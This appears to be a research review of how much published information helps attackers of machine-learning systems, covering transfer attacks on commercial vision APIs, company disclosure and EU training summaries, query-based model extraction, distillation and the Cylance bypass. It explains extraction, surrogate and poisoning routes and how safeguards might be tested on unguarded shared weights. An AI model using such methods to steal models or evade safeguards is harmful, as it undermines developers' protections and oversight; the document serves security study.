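Running an attack for more steps can improve it as much as giving the attacker more knowledge. Researchers usually stop a transfer attack after a fixed number of steps, often 40 for a targeted attack. One method in the review, MIDI-FGSM, went from under 20% success to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. Comparing attackers after the same number of steps may therefore measure how fast each attack converges rather than how much its information helps.

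An attacker who cannot query the target cannot reliably tell when to stop. In these experiments, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against one defended target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogate. An attacker with even a few queries could check whether the attack was working on the target.

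Ge's and Demontis's teams did not test attackers with less similar data, and the review by Suya and colleagues does not fill that gap. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker with plenty of data that only resemble the target's as perhaps the most relevant practical scenario, but none of the 164 attacks they reviewed assumes such an attacker. Attackers in the literature have either data from the target's own distribution or too little data to train a good model. The review does cite one study in which attack success fell significantly once the attacker's data no longer overlapped closely with the target's.

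### Transfer to commercial services

Attackers of commercial services know much less about their targets than attackers in most laboratory experiments. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks under these conditions on the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained surrogate models on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, used nine algorithms to make adversarial examples from 200 pictures, and sent the examples to each service.

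The services return several labels with confidence scores, from a vocabulary far larger than ImageNet's, so a service may label a picture of a baseball "sports". Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class and counted an attack as successful if the service returned none of them with enough confidence. They also recorded how often the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

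| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates are far below those for undefended models in the laboratory, although the middle column can include pictures that a service would have got wrong anyway. They are averages over every combination of surrogate and algorithm, so they describe an attacker who picks a combination at random. Choosing a better combination raised the rate considerably. In a further test with surrogates from another family, VGG, the statistical model fitted by Mao and colleagues implies a rate of about 45% against Google for a one-step attack on the best surrogate. The companies have probably replaced the models behind these services since 2022, so the percentages are probably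 out of date, but the comparison between surrogates is still informative.

Making a surrogate more accurate did not reliably make it more useful. Pretraining on all of ImageNet improved the surrogates' accuracy by about 5%, but made their adversarial examples 1.8 percentage points less likely to cause an error and 2 points more likely to produce the surrogate's own wrong label. Simpler surrogates were not consistently better either, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues found with smaller models. In the VGG family, a 16-layer network beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers.

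Mao and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained among surrogates of one family. The choice of service explained about 65% and the attack algorithm another 24%. Pretraining and changes to the surrogate's training data added about 1%, and the surrogate's depth almost nothing. But all the surrogates were trained on a small public dataset and were probably very different from the real models. None of them represents an attacker who knows how the company trained its model, so the results don't show that this knowledge would be useless.

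The most surprising result came from an attack that used almost no knowledge. Without computing a gradient, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every number in a picture up or down by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew the noise until the result fooled a surrogate. The correct label was then missing for 39.1% of the pictures at Google, 36.7% at Baidu, 25.4% at Alibaba and 16.5% at Amazon, well above the average for the ordinary attacks. The change is about three times the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiments and six times the limit for ImageNet. An attacker who doesn't mind visible noise apparently needs much less knowledge than one who wants to keep the change hidden.

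## What do AI companies publish about their models?

In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the attackers knew almost nothing about how Google or Amazon had trained their image classifiers. According to the argument from publication, a real attacker could learn much more by reading what the companies publish. This was once largely true. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, in enough detail for outsiders to build their own.

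Six years later, OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a kind of transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

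OpenAI's published description of GPT-4 does not contain enough detail to repeat the training. To run train(f, D, r), a reader needs the number and arrangement of the layers, the objective at each stage, the hyperparameters, and the data, including any filtering applied to it. The description omits these details, and a reader who guesses them can train a transformer that fits the description but has little else in common with GPT-4.

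### The decline in disclosure

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and of a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. But an embargo only delays a paper, so attackers may still get the method while the model is in use.

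*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more systematically by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition was apparently still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

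Some of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the index. In 2025, 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so Wan and colleagues searched public documents for the other six. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but withheld this figure in 2025.

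The companies disclosed the least about what someone would need to copy their models. They earned 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, 26% for computing, 31% for how they acquired data, and 38% for basic information about the model. They earned 69% each for how they release models and for their rules on acceptable use.

### Architecture, code, data and weights

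The table shows what five of the companies disclosed about their flagship models of 2025, according to Wan and colleagues.

| | IBM (Granite 3.3) | DeepSeek (R1) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed architecture | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Code for training the model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Size of the training data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
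| Enough detail to replicate the data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Computing used in the final training run | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| List of safety measures added in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of how well those measures work | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The process version of the argument holds for IBM, because people who read what it publishes come close to being translucent-box attackers. But IBM is an outlier. It scored 95 out of 100 and was the only company in the index to release code for training its model. The index has no separate indicator for hyperparameters, but training code normally includes most of them. A few public projects disclose at least as much as IBM. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data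 and training code.

Companies publish too little about how they build their closed flagship models to make the process version of the white-box assumption realistic. Anthropic earned three of the 34 points for information about how it built its model, all for how it acquires data, and OpenAI earned at most three. This secrecy is also typical of smaller releases. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which covers Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that most developers release models without the training code. The most common form of release in 2025 was an API, which lets customers' programs send queries to a model that stays on the company's computers.

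DeepSeek falls in between. Someone trying to repeat R1's training would know the architecture, the earlier model that DeepSeek started from, the amount of data, the hardware and how long the final run took. They would still have to collect their own data and write their own training code. The result might perform like R1, but its weights would differ because of the new data and code as well as the random seed.

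### What companies reveal about their defences

The pattern is partly reversed for defences. OpenAI and Anthropic earned 80% of the points for information about safety measures in the model, while DeepSeek earned 20%. OpenAI earned none of the points for basic information about the model, while Anthropic earned 25% and DeepSeek 75%. Closed companies have good reason to advertise their defences because customers and regulators want to know about them.

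AI companies describe their defences in general terms. Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Fable 5, a flagship model released in 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The safeguards include safety classifiers, models that screen for dangerous requests. Where these are triggered, Fable 5 scores about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8. An attacker therefore knows what kind of defence to expect and which subjects it covers, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum would call partial awareness. To train a surrogate of the classifiers, the attacker would also need examples of what Anthropic taught them to block.

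The fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights may be the more useful disclosure to an attacker. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but a dishonest partner could use it to test attacks on the exact weights of Fable 5 without Fable 5's extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

In a safety overview of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says new training techniques account for some of the model's increased resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Knowing that Astra has a defence helps attackers little, since they would assume so anyway. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, attackers gained much more when they could train surrogates with the target's own defence. None of the 13 companies in the index published enough for outsiders to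 reproduce its safety measures, or even its tests of them.

Companies also control who can query some of their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. Anyone without approval lacks even black-box access to it.

### Training summaries under the EU's AI Act

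Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if the model is free. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this duty began on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

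The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

- The company chooses one of three ranges for the amount of each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.
- It names the large public datasets it used. It has to name private datasets only if their use is already public, and can describe the others in general terms.
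- It names its web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, and gives the period of collection and a summary of the most important websites.
- It describes in general terms any data from its users, and names any models on the market that it used to generate synthetic data.

The law is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the Commission deliberately left out information that competitors would want. Companies can comply fully without revealing their exact mix of sources or their methods for selecting data and training models. The Commission treats those methods as confidential.

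The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None |
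| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Period of web crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Websites | Kinds of site, such as patent and legal resources | Kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics |
| Users' data | Conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Chats and coding sessions from users who agree or send feedback |
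| Sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Unnamed models |

Neither company names any websites. The Commission's notice is ambiguous about whether they should. A footnote refers to a list of domain names covering the top 10% by amount of content, while the main text calls for a summary "in a summarised narrative form". Both companies seem to have followed the main text.

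Other companies have been slow to comply or have published little of use. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four providers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab graded the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

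These summaries would not help an evader much. An evader can download Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and train a surrogate on it. But OpenAI and Anthropic filter the archive in ways they don't describe in detail, and combine it in unknown proportions with licensed, synthetic and user data that outsiders can't get. The range "more than 10 trillion" has no upper limit, so the evader doesn't know roughly how much text to use.

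The summaries are more useful to a poisoner. The attackers studied by Souly and colleagues only needed to get a few hundred documents into the training set, and the summaries confirm several routes, including public web pages and users' conversations. They also show how late web pages can still get in. Anthropic's crawler, for instance, was still collecting data for Opus 5 in July 2026, the month the company released the model. But a competent attacker would already have guessed that chatbots learn from the web. Such an attacker most needs to know how to get past the filters and whether a backdoor would survive the later stages of training, and the summaries omit both.

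### The cost of following a recipe

IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index to disclose how much they spent on building their models. IBM estimates that Granite 3 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights, cost $10 million:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Processing the data | $4 million |
| Searching for good hyperparameters | $2 million |
| Final pretraining run | $2 million |
| Later training and related experiments | $2 million |

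By these figures, an outsider who had IBM's processed data and hyperparameters could skip the first two steps and save $6 million. An outsider who had only a description of them would have to pay for both steps, and would probably end up with different data and settings.

A frontier model costs far more to train, but outsiders can only guess how much. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to process each token and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training it takes

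6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is ten times the figure AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs about $8 million. Training a model with ten times as many weights on three times as much text would cost 30 times as much, or about $250 million.

EU summaries are of little use for estimating these costs because they omit the number of weights and the exact amount of text. The estimates cover only a single pretraining run. If that run made up the same share of the total as it did at IBM, the full cost would be five times as high. Very few criminals could afford that, but a government or a rival company could. Such an attacker would also need the training recipe, which the developers of closed flagship models don't publish.

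### Released weights

Five of the 13 companies in the index released the weights of their flagship models: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Outsiders can therefore know the weights of these models without repeating the training. An attacker who wants to evade DeepSeek-R1, for example, can download it.

Releasing a model's weights does not reveal how it was trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. People who download these models therefore have the weights but not the method, the opposite of translucent-box attackers. That access suits an attacker who wants to evade the model, but not one who wants to poison the developer's next model.

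Released weights can also expose other companies' products to attack. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents and offers customers the resulting chatbot. Even if the bank keeps its new weights secret, an attacker can use the original model as a surrogate. In the linear example, if fine-tuning changed the weights from (3, −4) to (3.2, −3.7), the cosine between the old and new gradients would be 0.998, and an attack made with the public weights would work almost as well as one made with the bank's own. In a neural network, the similarity between the gradients depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's response to the attacker's inputs, which the attacker cannot determine from the public weights alone.

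The attacker first has to find out which model the bank started from. If the bank changed that model enough to count as the provider of a new general-purpose model under EU law, the Commission's template requires it to name the original. OpenAI's summary, by contrast, states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of any earlier model, so an attacker has no public original to download.

An attacker could still use an open-weight model as a surrogate for a closed one such as Astra. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, so capable surrogates are easy to find. But two equally capable models can have very different gradients. In tests by Mao and colleagues, more accurate surrogates were not reliably better for attacking commercial services.

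## What can attackers find out that companies do not publish?

An attacker who learns too little from a company's publications may still be able to query its model. The model's answers depend on its weights, and so indirectly on its architecture and training. Researchers have used such answers to train surrogate models, to infer how a company trained its model, and sometimes to calculate the weights. Publication adds less to an attacker's knowledge when the attacker can learn more this way.

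### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained surrogates on data that the target itself had labelled. Their attacker sees only labels, doesn't know the architecture or the training data, and starts with about 100 pictures of the right general kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit. The attacker then repeats three steps:

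1. Query the target with the new pictures and record its labels.
2. Train a surrogate on all the pictures labelled so far.
3. For each picture, compute how the surrogate's score for the recorded label changes with each pixel, and make a new picture by moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The third step picks inputs where the model's output changes quickly, so that a few queries reveal a lot about the boundaries between labels. Surrogates trained on pictures of random noise learned nothing useful. The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

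Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained models on data that customers uploaded. They uploaded the MNIST digits to their own accounts and attacked the resulting models without knowing how the services had trained them. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.2% of the adversarial examples. For Amazon and Google, they tried two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its score into a probability). The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each service mislabelled.

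| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, chosen more carefully | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These results are a decade old, and the task was easy for the attacker, who could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about ten times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. But the attack uses queries very efficiently, because the attacker makes 800 queries once and can then create any number of adversarial examples. An attacker who estimates gradients from queries has to query the model again for each picture.

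The attacker hardly needed the provider's data either. When the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, MetaMind's model still mislabelled 78.7% of the examples.

Knowing the target's architecture helped more than Papernot and colleagues suggest. They tried nine surrogate architectures against a target they had trained themselves and concluded that the choice had a limited impact. Images made with the surrogate that copied the target's architecture fooled the target 75.7% of the time, compared with 43.5% to 66% for the other eight. The gap narrowed when the attacker could change the images more. The success rate fell most when the surrogate had no convolutional layers, but these are standard for images, so an attacker would probably have included them anyway. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that such surrogates also work against targets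 that are not neural networks, including decision trees and several other kinds of model.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Sometimes an attacker can calculate the target's weights instead of approximating its behaviour. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which computes a probability p from d inputs:

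p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is the list of d weights and b is the constant. Rearranging the formula gives

w·x + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. With d + 1 independent equations, the attacker can solve for all of them.

Suppose the weights are (3, −4) and the constant is 1. The attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the service returns probabilities of 0.7311, 0.9820 and 0.0474. The formula turns these into scores of 1, 4 and −3. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 3 and −4. A query at (2, 0) instead of (0, 1) would have added nothing, because the first two answers already determine the score there. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would get weights of about 2.90 and −3.94, which point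 in almost the same direction.

Because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, the attacker now has the whole model and never needs to query it again.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted two-class logistic regressions using 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. Extracting a ten-class model of handwritten digits from Amazon's service took 70 seconds and 650 queries, one for each of the model's unknown parameters. They also used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and the copy gave the same label as the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. As in Papernot's experiments, the researchers had trained the target models themselves.

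Returning only labels would slow the attack but not stop it. Tramèr and colleagues still obtained copies that matched more than 99% of the target's labels, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Extraction can also expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training set. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

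These attacks depend on knowing the features and the kind of model, which some of the services told their customers. An attacker who knows both and can see precise probabilities can therefore find the parameters of a simple model without having its training data.

### Inferring the architecture and the training method

If a company doesn't reveal f, an attacker may be able to work out parts of it. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of digit classifiers that differed in 12 attributes, including architecture, training algorithm and share of the training data. They then trained another model to guess these attributes from a classifier's answers to 100 pictures. The table shows how often this model guessed correctly for classifiers it had not seen before.

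| Attribute | Chance | With 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training used dropout | 50% | 94.6% |
| Training algorithm | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% |
| Which part of the data it learned from | 14.3% | 90% |
| Average of all 12 | 34.9% | 73.4% |

These results came from classifiers that returned a probability for every digit. When the classifiers returned only the top label, the average fell to 39.5%, barely better than chance, because accurate classifiers nearly always agree on the label. Using one specially designed picture for each attribute raised the average to 52.7%, still with only the top label returned.

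The method needs many models that resemble the target. Oh and colleagues took 40 days to train theirs on a single graphics processor. Nobody could train thousands of frontier language models for this purpose. For ImageNet, the researchers used 19 public classifiers from five architecture families, and with 100 queries they identified the target's family 90.4% of the time.

They then attacked these classifiers with surrogates chosen according to what the attacker knew.

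| What the attacker knows about the target | Pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its family | 82.2% |
| Its family, as inferred from queries | 85.7% |
| Its family, for certain | 86.2% |
| Its weights | 100% |

This is the most direct measurement of what publishing an architecture adds. Being told the architecture family would gain an attacker 4 points without query access to the target, but only half a point with it. With 100 pictures, a half-point gap could be due to chance. Having the weights adds another 14 points.

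Oh and colleagues conclude that it is hard to draw a line between white-box and black-box models. This is fair for knowledge of how a model was built, some of which attackers can infer from its answers. But their own figures show a clear difference between knowing a model's family and having its weights.

### One layer of a production language model

OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, and Google did not publish the size of PaLM-2, its language model at the time. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that answers from the companies' services revealed part of what the companies had withheld.

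A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into one score, called a logit, for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. This layer is an l × h table of weights, W. The vocabulary is much larger than h. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. The logits therefore cannot all vary independently, and an attacker can exploit this constraint.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a single internal number. Its logits for two prompts might be (1, 2, −3) and (3, 6, −9). The second list is three times the first, and every further list will also be a multiple of it, so the attacker concludes that h, the number of internal numbers, is 1 and that W, the weights that turn them into logits, is some multiple of (1, 2, −3). The attacker can't tell which multiple, because doubling W and halving the internal number would leave every logit unchanged.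 For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of logits and finds h by counting how many are linearly independent. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

No service returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. An attacker could reconstruct the full list of logits by raising four tokens at a time into the top five and comparing each with a fixed reference token. The table gives the results for five OpenAI models, which Carlini and colleagues attacked with the company's permission.

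| Model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

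OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest stopping customers from raising logits and viewing log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker who sees no probabilities can still recover the logits if the service lets customers adjust them.

The value of h gives a rough idea of a model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences from learning the layer. They also see no obvious way to recover the layers before it, because the rest of the model is nonlinear.

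### Extracting a whole network

Researchers have extracted complete neural networks, but only small ones. Most of their attacks target networks whose internal units use the ReLU function, which passes on a unit's total if positive and outputs zero otherwise. As an input changes, each of the network's scores follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, where the line bends.

Suppose one unit computes 3x₁ − 4x₂, and the next layer multiplies its output by 2. The unit adds nothing to the network's gradient while it is off, and (6, −8) while it is on. An attacker who finds where the unit switches on and measures the gradient on both sides learns that its weights are proportional to (3, −4). A unit with weights (3, −4) and a multiplier of 2 behaves identically to one with weights (6, −8) and a multiplier of 1, so the attacker can't tell them apart and doesn't need to. After recovering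 the first layer, the attacker uses it to work on the second, and so on.

Errors in recovering one layer carry over to the layers after it. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that earlier attacks could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. Its improved methods extract considerably deeper networks in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Rounding errors remain the main obstacle.

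Those attacks need exact scores, but another group uses only labels. In 2025, Carlini and other co-authors claimed that their label-only attack also ran in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this because the claim assumes that every unit is on for half of all inputs. Some units are almost always on, so the attacker rarely finds their bends. The paper proposes a workaround, but describes both the original attack and its own as "entirely theoretical" because they assume noise-free measurements.

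*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) shows that labels-only extraction is still far from practical. The researchers combined partial recovery of the weights with training on the target's labels. For two CIFAR-10 networks, their reconstructions agreed with the originals on 56.4% and 58.3% of pictures. To get this far, parts of their program read the targets' gradients, internal activations and true weights, which a real attacker would not have. Agreement was much higher, at least 98.9%, for their two smallest artificial networks.

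According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), researchers extended these attacks to convolutional networks this year, but nobody has managed a labels-only attack on convolutional networks that use max pooling, a common type of layer.

Language models are much harder targets. Carlini and colleagues point out that these models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. They also contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens and which the ReLU attacks can't handle. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) addresses attention, but in a simplified setting with no immediate implications for real models. A follow-up, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), explains that the earlier method recovers a single attention unit with a number of queries that grows as the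 square of the input's dimension. Its extension to several units requires the attacker to already know something about their structure. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judges complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

Publication helps attackers with full extraction, because they usually have to know the model's architecture. *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) assumes the attacker knows the exact architecture, because many companies release their architectures while keeping the weights secret. However, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also keep the architectures of their flagship models secret.

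### Copying a rival's behaviour

A company can acquire a competitor's capabilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but most of the leading closed providers forbid customers to distill the providers' models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's counts of over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic also claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic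 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

If these figures are right, each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average, so only a very strict per-account limit would have mattered.

OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to CNN's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI's accusation when CNN published the article. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the same charge a year earlier.

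These accusations come from competitors, and the counts come from Anthropic's own investigation. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Similar US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model followed in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside experts objected that there was no evidence for these claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

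Even successful distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing its weights. The new model may have a different architecture and size, in which case its weights don't correspond to the original's. Biswas and colleagues note that two models can agree on every test input without having the same weights. Some differences in the weights, such as the order of a network's units, don't matter to an attacker, but others do, because a copy learns from the questions its developer asked and may behave differently on other inputs, including adversarial examples.

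A distilled model can still be a useful surrogate, as Papernot's experiments showed for digits. But an attacker would learn little about how the original responds to dangerous requests from a copy trained on answers about programming. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, they would be poor surrogates for attacking those safeguards, since Ge and colleagues found that attacks built on undefended surrogates often failed against defended targets.

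### Theft of weights

An attacker who stole the stored model would know every weight, no matter what the company had published or how strictly it limited queries. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* describes the recovery of weights and architecture as a particular concern for models that run on phones and other devices, because an attacker may have physical access to the hardware. If a model runs only on the company's servers, a thief would have to break into them or get help from an insider.

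## Have attackers used published methods against deployed systems?

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry closely resembles the argument from publication. According to that entry, as reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Search Open Technical Databases*, an attacker may search papers, preprints and technical blogs, including those by the victim's own employees. Companies often train a publicly available architecture on private data, so an attacker who learns which architecture a company uses can build a more realistic "proxy model", or surrogate.

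MITRE grades the evidence for each attack technique on three levels, defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Searching technical publications is rated "demonstrated", according to PromptRiskDB's *Search Open Technical Databases*, a 2026 copy of the ATLAS data. The entry lists eight cases, all exercises. Two narrower entries, one for journals and conference papers and one for technical blogs, are rated only "feasible". By contrast, MITRE rates collecting public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as "realized".

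A rating of "demonstrated" means that the technique was part of a successful exercise, but not that it contributed much. Publications contributed most to the replication of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which did not involve an attack on a deployed system. In 2019, researchers at Brown University used OpenAI's technical description and open-source components to replicate the model before OpenAI released the full version. Publishing the process used to build GPT-2 did make the white-box assumption realistic for that model, but OpenAI no longer publishes this much about its flagship models.

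### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed it in 2019. According to ATLAS's record of the case, in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, the researchers first read Cylance's public talks and patents. They then turned on the product's detailed logging, which showed them the scores, and reverse engineered the rest.

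The researchers' own account, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), gives the publications a smaller role. It starts with the logging and mentions the talks and patents only in passing. One of these sources described the detector as an "ensemble", a group of models, and the researchers found a component with that word in its name in the product's code. The description may have saved them some searching, but they would probably have found the component anyway.

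Nearly everything else came from the product, because Cylance had installed the whole trained model on its customers' computers. The model was encrypted, but the researchers could load it with Cylance's own code and score any file. They found that the detector turned each file into 7,000 features and passed these through three tables of weights, and that a short list of exceptions could override the network's classification.

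The researchers therefore knew the network's weights but very little about how Cylance had trained it. They looked for features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the score, and did not compute a gradient.

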